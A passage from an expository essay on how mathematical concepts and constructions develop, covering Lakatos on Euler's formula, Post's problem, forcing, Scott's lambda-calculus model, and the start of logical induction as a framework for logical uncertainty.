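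Monster-adjustment reinterprets an apparent exception so that it fits the formula. One of Kepler's star-shaped solids is a clear example. If its faces are taken to be 12 five-pointed stars, it has 12 corners and 30 edges, and corners minus edges plus faces equals −6. If its faces are taken to be the 60 triangles visible from outside, it has 32 corners and 90 edges, and the result is 2. In 1863 Ludwig Matthiessen claimed to find hidden edges and faces in every exception, including those with tunnels and cavities. With the frame, one could count two invisible faces covering the opening at the front and back, which raises the result from 0 to 2, but the only reason to count them is to make the formula hold.

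Lakatos prefers lemma-incorporation, which finds the lemma (an intermediate claim in the proof) that the exception violates and makes it a condition of the theorem. The hollow cube and the frame both violate the lemma that the surface can be laid flat once a face is removed. The revised theorem states the formula only for polyhedra that satisfy this lemma, which are called simple. The condition also excludes the joined tetrahedra, although nobody chose it with them in mind.

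The next exception is a small cube standing in the middle of a larger cube's top face. It is simple, but 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. This time the proof fails at the step of drawing diagonals, because the face around the foot of the small cube is a ring. One diagonal across a ring doesn't divide it, so it adds an edge without adding a face. The theorem must therefore also require every face to be simply connected, which here means that any diagonal cuts it in two.

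*Unbounded analysis* advises researchers to state what is wrong with an answer and add that to the list of desiderata. This can lead to either exception-barring or lemma-incorporation. Researchers who add a desideratum for each bad case they happen to meet are barring exceptions. For lemma-incorporation, they would have to find the step in the argument for their design that fails in the bad case.

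### Concepts that come from proofs

According to *Proofs and Refutations (II)* and the later parts of the dialogue, good concepts arise this way. Cauchy's argument needs a polyhedron whose surface can be stretched flat after losing a face, and nobody would have thought to sort crystals by that property just by looking at them. Lakatos calls such a concept proof-generated because it describes what the proof needs.

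Such a concept may include more than the one it replaces. A globe with a map of countries on it satisfies both new conditions if no country surrounds another, so the formula holds for it, though few people in 1750 would have called it a polyhedron. August Crelle noticed in the 1820s that the faces could be bent, and by the 1860s Arthur Cayley, Johann Listing and Camille Jordan had remarked that the edges could be curved.

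The method does not guarantee that the conditions are now complete. A cylinder has three faces, two circular edges and no corners, so its total is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1 instead of 2. Its faces have no diagonals, so it trivially meets the condition that every diagonal cuts its face in two. The cylinder is therefore a counterexample that satisfies the theorem's conditions when they are read literally. The theorem needs another condition, for instance that every edge ends in corners.

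### The formula in topology

Topology is the study of properties that survive bending and stretching without tearing or gluing. In topology, the formula for a surface with g holes is

V − E + F = 2 − 2g

if the surface is that of a solid, is in one piece, and has only faces that one could flatten into discs. A sphere has g = 0. As Bağçe and Başkent (2009), in *An Examination of Counterexamples in Proofs and Refutations*, point out, the picture frame can be inflated only into a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A torus has g = 1, which gives 0.

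One of Lakatos's pupils derives the formula by gluing polyhedra together. Two ordinary polyhedra have a combined total (corners minus edges plus faces) of 4. Gluing them along one matching face removes those two faces, while equal numbers of corners and edges merge and cancel out, so the total is 2. Gluing two C-shaped bars at both ends to make a frame removes four faces, so the total is 0. Gluing both ends of another such bar to the frame adds 2 and removes 4, which gives a surface with two holes and a total of −2. Every further hole subtracts 2.

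The total also doesn't depend on how one divides the surface, because a new corner in the middle of an edge adds one corner and one edge, and a new edge across a face adds one edge and one face.

The patched theorems identified polyhedra for which V − E + F is 2, and the topological formula also gives the value for the exceptions. The hollow cube has two spherical surfaces, so its total is 2 + 2 = 4. A ring-shaped face adds 1 because it lacks an edge that would turn it into a disc. The small cube on the large one therefore has a total of 2 + 1 = 3, and the frame with uncut front and back has a total of 0 + 1 + 1 = 2.

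Lhuilier had already found a formula that did some of this. He started from 2, added 2 for each cavity, subtracted 2 for each tunnel and made a correction for ring-shaped faces. But for a cube with a cavity shaped like a picture frame, his rule gives 4, whereas the correct total is 2 for the outer surface plus 0 for the inner one. His rule also leaves unclear how to count a tunnel that branches. Topologists define g as the largest number of non-touching closed cuts that leave the surface in one piece. By that definition, a Y-shaped tunnel with three openings gives g = 2.

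The exceptions therefore became instances of a general theory, so this case counts as generalised. Some evidence suggests that they also helped people find the theory. In 1861 Cayley and Listing each studied such exceptions and saw that they needed a new theory, and Listing became one of the founders of topology. Lebesgue later wrote that topology's first important notions came from the study of polyhedra. But topology also had other sources. Riemann introduced simply connected regions in 1851 in his work on functions, and J. C. Becker applied the idea to polyhedra in 1869.

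### Uniform convergence

Lakatos's other main example comes from the foundations of calculus. In his textbook of 1821, Cauchy stated that if infinitely many continuous functions have a sum at every point, the sum is continuous too. A series that Joseph Fourier had studied in 1807 contradicts this:

sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

Every term is continuous, but the sum is discontinuous at π. It rises steadily to about 1.57 as x approaches π from below, equals 0 at π, and starts again from about −1.57 just above π.

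Feferman (1981), in *The Logic of Mathematical Discovery Vs. the Logical Structure of Mathematics*, finds this example clearer than the polyhedra and shows where the proof fails. To show that the sum f has nearly the same value at nearby points x and y, Cauchy compares it with the sum of the first n terms, written sₙ. For large n, sₙ(x) is close to f(x) and sₙ(y) is close to f(y). Since sₙ is continuous, sₙ(x) is also close to sₙ(y). But the n needed at y may be larger than the n needed at x, and may grow without limit as y approaches x. In Fourier's series, for example, any finite number of terms adds up to 0 at π and to nearly 0 just to the left of it, where f is about 1.57.

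Niels Henrik Abel pointed out in 1826 that the theorem "suffers exceptions" and limited himself to power series, for which he could prove what he needed. Lakatos calls this exception-barring. In 1847 Philipp Seidel went back to Cauchy's proof and found the missing assumption, which mathematicians now call uniform convergence. It requires that for every margin of error there is a single number N such that, for all n ≥ N, sₙ is within that margin of f at every x. The proof works with this assumption, which also explains why Weierstrass's function is continuous.

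The physicist George Stokes found the same concept independently. Still, Seidel's work is Lakatos's best evidence, because Seidel found the concept by examining a failed proof.

### Objections to Lakatos's account

The polyhedron case is weaker evidence because Lakatos's dialogue doesn't describe events as they happened. Lakatos himself calls it "rationally reconstructed" history and leaves the real history to the footnotes, some of which undermine the story. Cauchy didn't think of the surface as rubber, and he kept its faces rigid. Lhuilier didn't know of Cauchy's proof when he found his exceptions. Mathematicians took decades to question the steps of the proof, which the pupils in the dialogue do at once.

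Lakatos later reconstructed Cauchy's theorem as well. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson gave a rigorous theory of infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Lakatos argued that if Cauchy meant x to include points infinitely close to ordinary ones, his theorem was correct. Feferman replies that Cauchy had no coherent theory of infinitesimals to recover, and takes the episode as a warning about this way of writing history.

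Feferman also doubts that much mathematics develops as Lakatos describes. Lakatos dated the method to the 1840s, which leaves the earlier growth of mathematics largely unexplained. Mathematicians adopted imaginary numbers and the points at infinity of projective geometry without needing a counterexample to make them do so. They developed group theory and linear algebra to organise results they already had. In the history of number theory, no criticism of a proof has led anyone to revise the concept of a whole number.

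Another of Feferman's complaints is that all of Lakatos's conjectures have the form "every A is B", while mathematicians also prove that things exist, for example that ruler and compass can construct a regular polygon with 17 sides. A counterexample can't refute such a construction, but it can refute a claim that someone builds on it, such as that every reasoner with certain properties is a good one. Lakatos's method could be useful for claims of this second kind in agent foundations.

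In *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist*, the philosopher Corfield (2009) agrees that mathematicians refine concepts through argument, but he doubts that any single pattern describes how. Lakatos gives no account of how concepts change once a theory has axioms. Corfield's own example is a series of discussions about how to generalise the notion of a smooth space, and he thinks it would be quite unfair to describe them as proofs and refutations.

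### Barring monsters on principle

Lakatos treats monster-barring as a way of avoiding criticism, yet one of Delta's definitions turned out well. Delta defined a polyhedron as a surface to exclude the hollow cube. This later became the natural definition because mathematicians had come to study surfaces for their own sake.

The geometer Alexander Grothendieck proposed a far more ambitious exclusion. In a section of *Sketch of a Programme* (written in 1984), he denounced "so-called 'general' topology" and looked for a "tame" one. General topology defines continuity so broadly that it admits curves that fill a whole square. According to *On Grothendieck's tame topology* (2016), he wanted to recast the subject to suit shapes like those defined by polynomial equations and inequalities, such as the disc x² + y² ≤ 1.

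Some mathematicians think that o-minimal structures, which logicians developed in the 1980s, make this idea precise. An o-minimal structure is a family of admissible sets of points on the line, in the plane and in spaces of any higher dimension. It includes the sets defined by polynomial equations and inequalities. Unions, intersections, complements and products of admissible sets must also be admissible, as must the projections formed by dropping a coordinate. The decisive condition applies only to admissible sets on the line, each of which must consist of finitely many points and intervals.

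That condition also restricts the admissible sets in every other dimension. The graph of the sine function over the whole line is not admissible, because it crosses zero infinitely often. If a function on an interval has an admissible graph, one can cut the interval into finitely many pieces, on each of which the function is continuous and only rises, only falls or stays constant. Ampère had assumed something similar of all continuous curves, but for functions with admissible graphs it is a theorem. Such a function also has a derivative at all but finitely many points, which excludes Weierstrass's function. Euler's count generalizes to admissible sets, since one can divide any such set into finitely many simple cells, and the number of even-dimensional cells minus the number of odd-dimensional cells is the same for every division.

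De Jonquières added a clause to exclude each monster he met. O-minimality excludes monsters through one condition, which many different structures satisfy, and it is a criterion in the sense used for ideal reasoners. It can't be used to study Brownian paths, because it excludes them along with most continuous functions. But it has had consequences well outside topology, including in number theory, where Jonathan Pila used it in 2011 to prove important cases of the André–Oort conjecture.

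## Constructions made to order in logic: Post's problem, forcing and models of the lambda calculus

Lakatos described how concepts change when a counterexample refutes a conjecture. Researchers in agent foundations more often start with a list of properties and no object that has them all. The closest parallels to this come from mathematical logic. In 1944 Emil Post asked whether there is a set of numbers with a certain combination of properties, and two other people built one twelve years later. In 1963 Paul Cohen built a model of set theory to meet requirements set in advance, and in 1969 Dana Scott did the same for the lambda calculus.

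### Post's problem

A set of whole numbers is computable if a program can decide whether any given number is in it. The set is computably enumerable, or c.e., if a program can list its members, in any order and perhaps without end. The halting problem, the set of all programs that eventually stop, is c.e. because a program can run all programs side by side and list each one that stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is not computable.

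A set A is computable from a set B if some program can decide A when it is allowed to look up, at any step, whether a number is in B. Two sets have the same Turing degree if each is computable from the other. Every c.e. set is computable from the halting problem, and Post asked whether any c.e. set is neither computable nor able to compute the halting problem. The answer matters, as *Post's problem* (Mayr, 2023) explains, because many undecidable problems from ordinary mathematics, such as whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, can be coded as c.e. sets. If the answer were no, these problems would all have the same Turing degree, so there would in effect be only one.

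Post began by looking for a criterion that would force a c.e. set to lie in between, and he hoped that a thin enough complement (the numbers left out of the set) would do this. He defined a simple set as a c.e. set whose complement is infinite but has no infinite c.e. subset. No simple set is computable, because its complement would then be c.e. too. But some simple sets compute the halting problem. Even among the maximal sets, which have the thinnest complements, some compute it and others do not. Robert Soare showed that a rearrangement of the c.e. sets that preserves inclusion can carry any maximal set to any other, a result that *The Complexity of Orbits of Computably Enumerable Sets* (2007) describes as the final blow to Post's programme. No property stated purely in terms of inclusion can therefore distinguish the maximal sets that compute the halting problem from those that do not.

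### The priority method

Albert Muchnik in 1956 and Richard Friedberg in 1957 independently solved the problem without any such criterion. Each built two c.e. sets, A and B, neither of which is computable from the other. A therefore lies strictly between the computable sets and the halting problem. If A were computable, it would be computable from B, and if the halting problem were computable from A, every c.e. set would be too, including B.

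In 1954, Stephen Kleene and Post had already built two sets, neither of which computes the other, but their sets were not c.e. Their method required knowing in advance whether a program would ever give an answer. Someone listing a c.e. set can use only the computations that have finished so far, and can never take a number off the list.

Any given program has two requirements, P and Q. P is that the program must fail to decide A when it can look things up in B, and Q is that it must fail to decide B when it can look things up in A.

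To meet P alone, we choose a number, say 7, and keep it out of A for now. We run the program on 7, with B as listed so far. If the program never outputs "7 is not in A", it fails to decide A, because 7 stays out of A. If it does output that answer, we put 7 into A, and from then on keep new numbers out of the part of B that the program looked up. The program will go on giving the same answer, which is now wrong. We can meet Q in the same way with the sets exchanged, starting with, say, 5.

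The two strategies can interfere:

1. The computation for Q finishes first. The program has looked up whether 7 is in A, found that it is not, and answered that 5 is not in B. We put 5 into B. To keep the program's answer wrong, 7 must stay out of A.
2. Later the computation for P finishes, with the answer that 7 is not in A. To meet P, we have to put 7 into A, and this may change the program's answer about 5.

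Friedberg and Muchnik ranked one requirement above the other. If P ranks higher, 7 goes into A, and the work on Q starts again with a new number larger than any that the computation for P looked up. What happens to that number cannot affect P. P needs no further action, so nothing disturbs the second attempt at Q.

The full construction ranks all the requirements in one infinite list, and meeting one requirement can undo work only on those below it. Work on the first requirement never has to restart. Work on the second may have to restart once, on the third 3 times, and on the eleventh 1,023 times. The number of restarts is always finite, so the construction eventually meets every requirement, although someone watching it generally can't tell whether work on a given requirement will have to restart again.

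According to *Friedberg-Muchnik theorem reexamined*, the original pair of sets already shows that two c.e. degrees need not have a greatest degree below both, although nobody had designed the sets to have this property.

### A fertile method and a natural example

The priority method became the main technique for studying c.e. sets. In 1964 Gerald Sacks proved that whenever one c.e. degree lies below another, there is a third between them, using a version of the method in which a requirement may be injured infinitely many times. Others developed still more complicated versions. Alistair Lachlan tried to give the method a general framework, first one based on games and another based on Baire's theorem about meagre sets. But researchers have usually had to rebuild the apparatus for each of the hardest arguments.

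The priority method is clearly fertile, because people can use it to build objects for other lists. But nobody is known to have found a natural example of an intermediate set. Mathematicians would need to have had some reason to study such a set before they asked about its degree, just as they had reason to study the equations in Mayr's example.

Some logicians have tried to get around this by redefining "natural". Fenner (1999), in *Natural examples*, quotes Joe Shipman's proposal to call a degree natural if it has a short description. Shipman expected one of Friedberg and Muchnik's own sets to best meet this standard, but he saw a problem if its degree depended on the programming language used to define it.

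There has been more progress on natural classes of sets. In 1991 Leo Harrington and Soare found a property, stated using only inclusion among c.e. sets, that guarantees an intermediate degree. The property is close to what Post wanted, but it is complicated. A more attractive class consists of the K-trivial sets, whose first n digits (1 for each number in the set, 0 for each number outside it) are never much harder to describe than the number n itself. Rod Downey, Denis Hirschfeldt, André Nies and Frank Stephan showed in 2003 that no K-trivial set computes the halting problem, and a short construction without injuries produces a K-trivial set that is c.e. but not computable. K-triviality is interesting in its own right, but again nobody knows a natural individual set that is K-trivial and not computable.

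The answer can differ for other kinds of computer. *An Explicit Solution to Post's Problem over the Reals* shows that the set of rational numbers, which is not a contrived example, is intermediate for idealised machines that calculate with exact real numbers. *Post's problem for supertasks has both positive and negative solutions* shows that, for machines that can carry on after infinitely many steps, no single real number lies strictly between the computable ones and the halting problem, but some sets of real numbers do.

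### Martin's conjecture

*On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that the known natural Turing degrees are well-ordered, meaning that of any two, one is at least as hard as the other, and there is no infinite descending sequence. Turing degrees in general are not linearly ordered. The definitions of the natural degrees also relativise, which means they still work if every program may look things up in some set X. The halting problem for such programs is called the jump of X, written X′, and it is always strictly harder than X. If X and Y have the same degree, then so do X′ and Y′.

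One can also relativise the Friedberg–Muchnik construction to any set X, which gives a set strictly between X and X′. But the outcome depends on which computations finish first, so two sets X and Y of the same degree may yield sets of different degrees. Sacks asked whether any solution to Post's problem avoids this defect.

In the 1970s Donald Martin conjectured, in effect, that none does. Call a function from sets to sets degree-invariant if it takes sets of equal degree to sets of equal degree. Martin's conjecture is roughly that if f is such a function and is definable, then for all X above some degree, f(X) either has constant degree or has the same degree as a fixed term in the series X, X′, X″ and so on, which continues into the transfinite. The official version assumes the axiom of determinacy, which contradicts the axiom of choice and so excludes functions that exist only by arbitrary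 choices.

If a natural intermediate set relativised properly, it would give a function strictly between X and X′, which Martin's conjecture rules out. Lutz (2020), in *Recent progress on Martin's conjecture*, therefore mentions the conjecture as a partial explanation for the lack of natural intermediate examples. *Martin's Conjecture in the Enumeration Degrees* (2025) interprets Martin as defining "natural" in mathematical terms and then claiming that only the jumps qualify. The explanation is partial because someone might have good reasons to care about a set whose definition does not relativise.

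The evidence for the conjecture is substantial but mixed. Theodore Slaman and John Steel proved it for uniformly invariant functions, according to *The uniform Martin's conjecture for many-one degrees* (2016). For these functions, any pair of programs that translate X into Y and back determines, in the same way for every X and Y, programs that translate between the function's values at X and Y. However, the corresponding statement fails for the arithmetic degrees, a coarser classification with its own jump, according to *Part 1 of Martin's Conjecture for order-preserving and measure-preserving functions* (2023).

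No natural example seems to have turned up by late 2026 either. In October, Yu's *Order-preserving maps of the Turing degrees* (2026) still presented even the first part of Martin's statement as a conjecture. This part is the claim that an invariant function is eventually either constant in degree or at least as hard as its input. Patrick Lutz and Benny Siskind had proved it for functions that preserve the ordering of degrees, and Yu gave a new proof of their result.

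There was a major advance on a related question the same month. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Baire measurable functions induce only the trivial automorphism of the truth-table degrees*, builds on OpenAI's proof that the Turing degrees are rigid, meaning that the only rearrangement that preserves their order leaves every degree in place. Each intermediate degree therefore has a position in the ordering that no other degree could take. But this is true of every degree, however contrived, so rigidity cannot be what makes a few of them natural.

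### Cohen's model of set theory

In 1878 Cantor proposed the continuum hypothesis, that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of whole numbers or the set of all real numbers. Kurt Gödel showed in the late 1930s that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) cannot disprove it if they are consistent. He cut a model (a structure in which the axioms hold) down to a smaller one in which the hypothesis also holds. Cohen wanted a model in which all the axioms hold and the hypothesis fails, which would show that the axioms cannot prove it either.

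He obtained it by adding real numbers to a model M that is countable from the outside. Some sets in M are uncountable within M, because the lists that would count them are not in M. Many real numbers are also missing from M, but adding the wrong one can produce a structure that violates the axioms. A single infinite sequence of 0s and 1s can encode the ordering of all the ordinals in M (ordinals are the numbers set theorists use to count beyond the finite). If that sequence were added, the axioms would require an ordinal larger than any in M, and the enlarged structure has none.

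Cohen's solution was a sequence with no special features. A finite string such as 0110 serves as a condition, which a sequence satisfies if it begins with that string. A collection of conditions is dense if every condition can be extended to one in the collection. The strings that contain a million 0s in a row are dense, since one can append a million 0s to any string. The strings that differ somewhere from a given sequence in M are also dense. A sequence is generic over M if it satisfies at least one condition from each dense collection in M. A generic sequence therefore contains a million 0s in a row and differs from every sequence in M.

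Generic sequences exist because M is countable. One can number the dense collections in M, start with any string, extend it to a member of the first collection, extend the result to a member of the second, and so on. The collections form another infinite list of requirements, but no injuries occur, because once a string meets a requirement, so do all its extensions. A generic sequence is typical in Baire's sense, because it lies outside every meagre set that has a suitable description in M. In the same sense, a typical continuous function has no derivative.

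A condition forces a statement if the statement is true in the enlarged model for every generic sequence that satisfies the condition. Cohen proved that this relation can be defined inside M, and that every statement true in the enlarged model is forced by some condition that the generic sequence satisfies. One can use these two facts to check that every axiom of ZFC still holds in the enlarged model.

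To make the continuum hypothesis fail, Cohen added ℵ₂ sequences at once, where ℵ₁ is the smallest uncountable size in M and ℵ₂ is the next. Each condition fixes finitely many digits of finitely many sequences. One can extend every condition so that any two given new sequences disagree at some digit, so the new sequences are all different and there are now at least ℵ₂ real numbers.

The enlarged model also keeps ℵ₁ uncountable and ℵ₂ larger than ℵ₁, because any collection of mutually incompatible conditions is countable. Suppose a new function sends the whole numbers into ℵ₁. For each whole number, M contains a countable list of candidates for the function's value. All these lists together are still countable in M, so the function misses most of ℵ₁. A similar argument shows that ℵ₂ cannot be matched with anything smaller. Hence, in the enlarged model, ℵ₁ is strictly between the sizes of the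 whole numbers and the real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis fails.

### Later versions of forcing

Cohen's own presentation was more complicated. He started from a model of Gödel's kind and built the new model in levels that imitated Gödel's. Scott and Robert Solovay realised that the levels were unnecessary. With Petr Vopěnka, they also developed Boolean-valued models, which do not need the countable model or the generic sequence.

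In a Boolean-valued model, a statement can have truth values other than true and false. Scott published a version in 1967 that uses probability. It starts with ℵ₂ infinite sequences of random coin tosses. The truth value of a statement about them is the event that it holds, and events that differ only by an event of probability zero count as the same. The value of "the fifth toss in the first sequence is heads" is an event of probability one half, and the value of "the first two sequences differ" is the certain event. Every axiom of ZFC has the certain event as its value, but the continuum hypothesis has the impossible event. Anything deduced from statements whose value is the certain event also has that value, so the axioms cannot imply the hypothesis. The same procedure gives Cohen's result if one ignores meagre sets instead of events of probability zero.

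This is a full reformulation. Someone who learns the subject this way may find nothing odd about the construction, and can see that Cohen's generic sequences and Scott's random ones are two instances of the same method. In the early 1970s William Lawvere and Myles Tierney gave another version based on sheaves, a tool from geometry.

Forcing also led to a new axiom, now called Martin's axiom, which Martin and Solovay studied in a 1970 paper. Under this axiom, for suitable kinds of condition, one can meet any family of dense collections together if there are fewer collections than real numbers. For countably many collections, this is a theorem, by the step-by-step argument above. The axiom also has consequences far from forcing. If it holds and the continuum hypothesis fails, then the union of any ℵ₁ sets of length zero also has length zero.

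Forcing has also been used to study the Turing degrees. Kjos-Hanssen describes an exposition by Marks in which the proof of rigidity uses Cohen's forcing. Yu's argument works in a model of set theory that Solovay built by forcing.

### Scott's model of the lambda calculus

Alonzo Church devised the lambda calculus in the 1930s as a formal language of functions. In its untyped form, everything is a function and can be applied to anything, including itself. Church and J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936 that the rules are consistent, but for decades the only known interpretations were built out of the language's own formulas. People wanted a space D of mathematical objects, independent of the language, in which every element acts as a function from D to D and every function from D to D corresponds to an element.

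This is impossible if taken literally. A set with two elements has 4 functions to itself, a set with three has 27, and Cantor's diagonal argument shows that infinite sets also have more such functions than elements. Suppose each element d of D stands for a function f_d. For each d, let g(d) be an element of D other than f_d(d). Then g differs from every f_d, so no element stands for it.

A model must also exclude any function that moves every element, such as the one that swaps the two elements of a two-element set, because every function F in the lambda calculus has a fixed point. To find one, let W be the function that takes x to F(x(x)). Then W(W) = F(W(W)), so W(W) is a fixed point of F.

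Scott solved this by admitting only functions that are continuous in a sense suited to computing. He ordered the elements of D by how much information they contain, with an element ⊥ ("bottom") for no information. A function is continuous if more information about the input never gives less about the output, and if any finite piece of information about the output depends on only a finite piece of information about the input. Programs behave this way because, by the time a program prints something, it has read only a finite amount of its input.

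Every continuous function f on such a space has a fixed point. The elements ⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)) and so on contain more and more information, and their limit is a fixed point. Programmers use the same process when they define a function in terms of itself. For example, the factorial is 1 at 0 and n times the factorial of n − 1 elsewhere. The first approximation gives a value only at 0, the next at 0 and 1, and so on, and the limit is the whole factorial function.

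Scott built his space in stages:

1. Let D₀ have two elements, ⊥ and ⊤, with ⊥ containing less information.
2. Let D₁ consist of the continuous functions from D₀ to itself. There are three: the constant ⊥, the identity and the constant ⊤. The swap is not continuous, because it turns more information into less.
3. Let D₂ consist of the continuous functions from D₁ to itself. There are 10 of these, compared with 27 functions in all. Continue in the same way.
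4. Each stage has a copy inside the next, and each element of the next stage has a best approximation in the one before. An element of the final space, D∞, is an infinite sequence with one entry from each stage, in which every entry is the best approximation to the one after it.

Applying one element of D∞ to another means applying the first element's entry at each stage to the second's entry at the stage before, then taking the limit of the results. Scott proved that D∞ is isomorphic to the space of continuous functions from D∞ to itself. Cantor's argument does not rule this out, because his function g need not be continuous. The two spaces have the same size because countably many finite pieces of information determine a continuous function.

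Domain theory, the study of such ordered spaces, grew rapidly from this work. Scott and Christopher Strachey used it to give programming languages a denotational semantics, in which each program stands for a mathematical object. Michael Smyth and Gordon Plotkin later developed a general method for solving equations between spaces, with D∞ as a solution to one of them. Plotkin also extended the theory to programs that can behave in more than one way on the same input.

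In 1977 Plotkin studied PCF, a small typed language based on unpublished work of Scott's, and found that Scott's spaces contain functions that no PCF program can compute. One of them returns "true" as soon as either of its two inputs is true, even if the other never arrives. PCF runs one computation at a time, so it could wait for ever for the input that never arrives. Models that avoid this mismatch without being built from the language itself appeared only in the 1990s, in work that treats a computation as a game between a program and its environment.

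### Three kinds of success

All three constructions met their lists of requirements, but they led to different things. Friedberg and Muchnik's construction led to a method that theorists can adapt to almost any list of requirements on c.e. sets, but the method does not show which requirements are worth having. An odd construction in agent foundations could succeed in the same way, by supplying a technique for building many more reasoners without giving any reason to think that one of them is ideal.

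Forcing also led to a criterion, that the sequence be generic over M. This single condition guarantees everything Cohen needed from the sequence and has many consequences he did not require. Boolean-valued models then made the criterion easier to understand. Nobody objects that there is no natural example of a generic sequence, because a generic sequence is supposed to have no distinguishing features.

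Scott's case is the closest to what agent foundations hopes for, because there were independent reasons for the restriction that made his construction possible. Requiring functions to be continuous removed Cantor's obstacle, and continuity was also a plausible account of what programs do. Scott had already used continuous functions between ordered spaces to interpret the typed lambda calculus before he built D∞. Earlier in the autumn of 1969, he had written a paper urging computer scientists to abandon the untyped calculus for a typed one, because he thought the untyped version had no mathematical meaning. The construction of D∞ a few weeks later proved him wrong and showed that his theory applied much more widely than he had thought.

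## Logical induction: from ad hoc priors to one criterion

Scott obtained his model of the lambda calculus by admitting only continuous functions. Logical induction, probably the best-known result in agent foundations, depends on a similar restriction on betting strategies. It gives an account of logical uncertainty, a problem that several earlier constructions had only partly solved.

### Why probability theory leaves no room for doubt

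A reasoner can resolve logical uncertainty, such as doubt about a digit of √10, by thinking for long enough. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts this with doubt about an unseen coin toss, which she can resolve only by looking. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise her probabilities after she sees the coin, but it doesn't help with the digit.

Let A be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If A is true, it is provable, and any statement logically implies a provable one, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies A. By the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of A. If A is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The laws therefore require a probability of 0 or 1 for every such statement about a digit of π, even before anyone calculates the digit.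 The statistician I. J. Good discussed this problem in 1950.

The usual Dutch book argument for these laws has the same defect. Ellery Eells noted in 1990 that a bookmaker can Dutch-book anyone who doesn't know a single logical fact that the bookmaker knows. If I give A a probability of 10 per cent, I will lose money to someone who has computed the digit, but that hardly shows 10 per cent was foolish. Eells, and Ian Hacking before him in 1967, wanted a weaker requirement that a limited reasoner could meet. Others proposed applying the laws only after the reasoner has proved the relevant implication. This leaves open what the probabilities should be before the proof, when the reasoner needs them.

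### Priors over sentences

In 1964 Haim Gaifman gave the definition of consistency that most later work uses. An assignment of probabilities is coherent, relative to a theory such as Peano arithmetic, if it meets three conditions:

- Every sentence that the theory proves has probability 1.
- Every sentence that the theory refutes has probability 0.
- If the theory proves that A and B are not both true, the probability of "A or B" is the sum of their probabilities.

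A coherent assignment amounts to a probability distribution over all the ways of completing the theory without contradiction. It describes a reasoner who has already worked out every logical consequence of the theory. No program can compute a coherent assignment for Peano arithmetic, because such a program could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is known to be impossible. At most, a program's probabilities can approach coherence as it runs.

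Abram Demski's 2012 prior has this property. It comes from a random process that builds a complete theory one axiom at a time, favouring simple axioms and rejecting any that contradict the earlier ones. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory. A program can approximate these chances by accepting axioms provisionally and discarding any that turn out to cause a contradiction. Demski also wanted to give a positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, even if the list is infinite.

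However, coherence in the limit guarantees little at any particular time. Suppose a slow program will output a single number. A reasoner could assign 100 per cent probability to each of "the output is 0" and "the output is 1" until the program finishes, and still be coherent in the limit. A good reasoner would notice much earlier that the two claims exclude each other.

In 2013, Marcus Hutter and co-authors added the requirement that a reasoner learn from examples. As it checks every case in turn, its probability for a true claim of the form "every number has property F" should approach 1, a condition that also goes back to Gaifman. They defined a coherent prior that meets this condition and avoids extreme probabilities on unsettled sentences. This is the prior that Sawin and Demski proved no computation could approximate. The approximation fails because the true "every number" claims include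 every true claim that a particular program never halts, and no program can approach, even in the limit, the probabilities of a coherent reasoner that is certain of all of them.

In the same year Paul Christiano and co-authors asked whether a coherent reasoner could know its own probabilities. Exact knowledge leads to a paradox. Let L be the sentence "L has a probability below one half". If its probability is below one half, a reasoner who knows this is certain that L is true, so the probability is 1. If its probability is one half or more, the reasoner is certain that L is false, so the probability is 0. Christiano and his co-authors required only that whenever a probability lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the reasoner is certain that it does. L can then have a probability of exactly one half. The reasoner is certain that the probability is within 0.001 of one half, or within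 any smaller margin, but can't tell whether it is below one half. They used Kakutani's theorem to prove that coherent assignments of this kind exist. The proof doesn't give a way to compute one, and it again concerns a reasoner who has finished thinking.

### The Benford test and inductive coherence

The lead author of the 2016 paper later wrote an account of how he got there, *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, 2018). His own first prior, from 2013, repeatedly looked for sets of sentences whose probabilities ought to add up to 1 and shifted them towards that total. He and Demski gave it up when they saw that learning "A implies B" could drastically lower the probability of B. (Sam Eisenstat later built a prior to deal with a related fault.)

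In 2014 Garrabrant proposed a more modest goal, called the Benford test. The Ackermann function grows so fast that its diagonal values begin 3, 7, 61 and then a number with far too many digits to write down. Nobody can compute the first digit of the later values, but by Benford's law it should be a 1 about 30.1 per cent of the time, since a number starts with 1 when the fractional part of its logarithm to base 10 is below log₁₀ 2, or 0.301. An algorithm passes the test if its probability for "the first digit of the nth value is 1" approaches 0.301 as n grows, and if it does equally well on any other sequence of sentences whose truth looks random to every fast program.

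After six months of failures, Garrabrant found an algorithm in March 2015 that passed, which he describes as "really hacky and ugly". It didn't obviously settle on a final probability even for a single sentence. He now had two algorithms with opposite strengths. Demski's prior became coherent in the limit, and the new one handled apparently random sentences. His next goal was to do both at once. One of his hopes was that this would force him to use something less hacky, which is what researchers generally hope a toy existence proof will lead to.

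As a step in that direction he defined inductive coherence in July 2015, and a paper with Benya Fallenstein and others followed in 2016. It requires three things of a reasoner's probabilities on day n:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If a fast program lists sentences each of which provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence on day n converges.
- If a fast program lists triplets of sentences, exactly one of which is provably true in each triplet, the probabilities in the nth triplet on day n add up to nearly 1 for large n.

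These conditions imply coherence in the limit, and the last also covers sentences that nobody has settled yet. Fallenstein found that a modified version of Demski's prior satisfies all three. But the conditions don't involve frequencies. For example, a reasoner could assign probabilities of 98, 1 and 1 per cent to the claims that some enormous number leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. These probabilities add up correctly, even if each remainder occurs a third of the time.

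### The criterion

The logical induction criterion treats probabilities as prices. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price between $0 and $1 for every sentence and must buy or sell shares at that price. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A deductive process slowly publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

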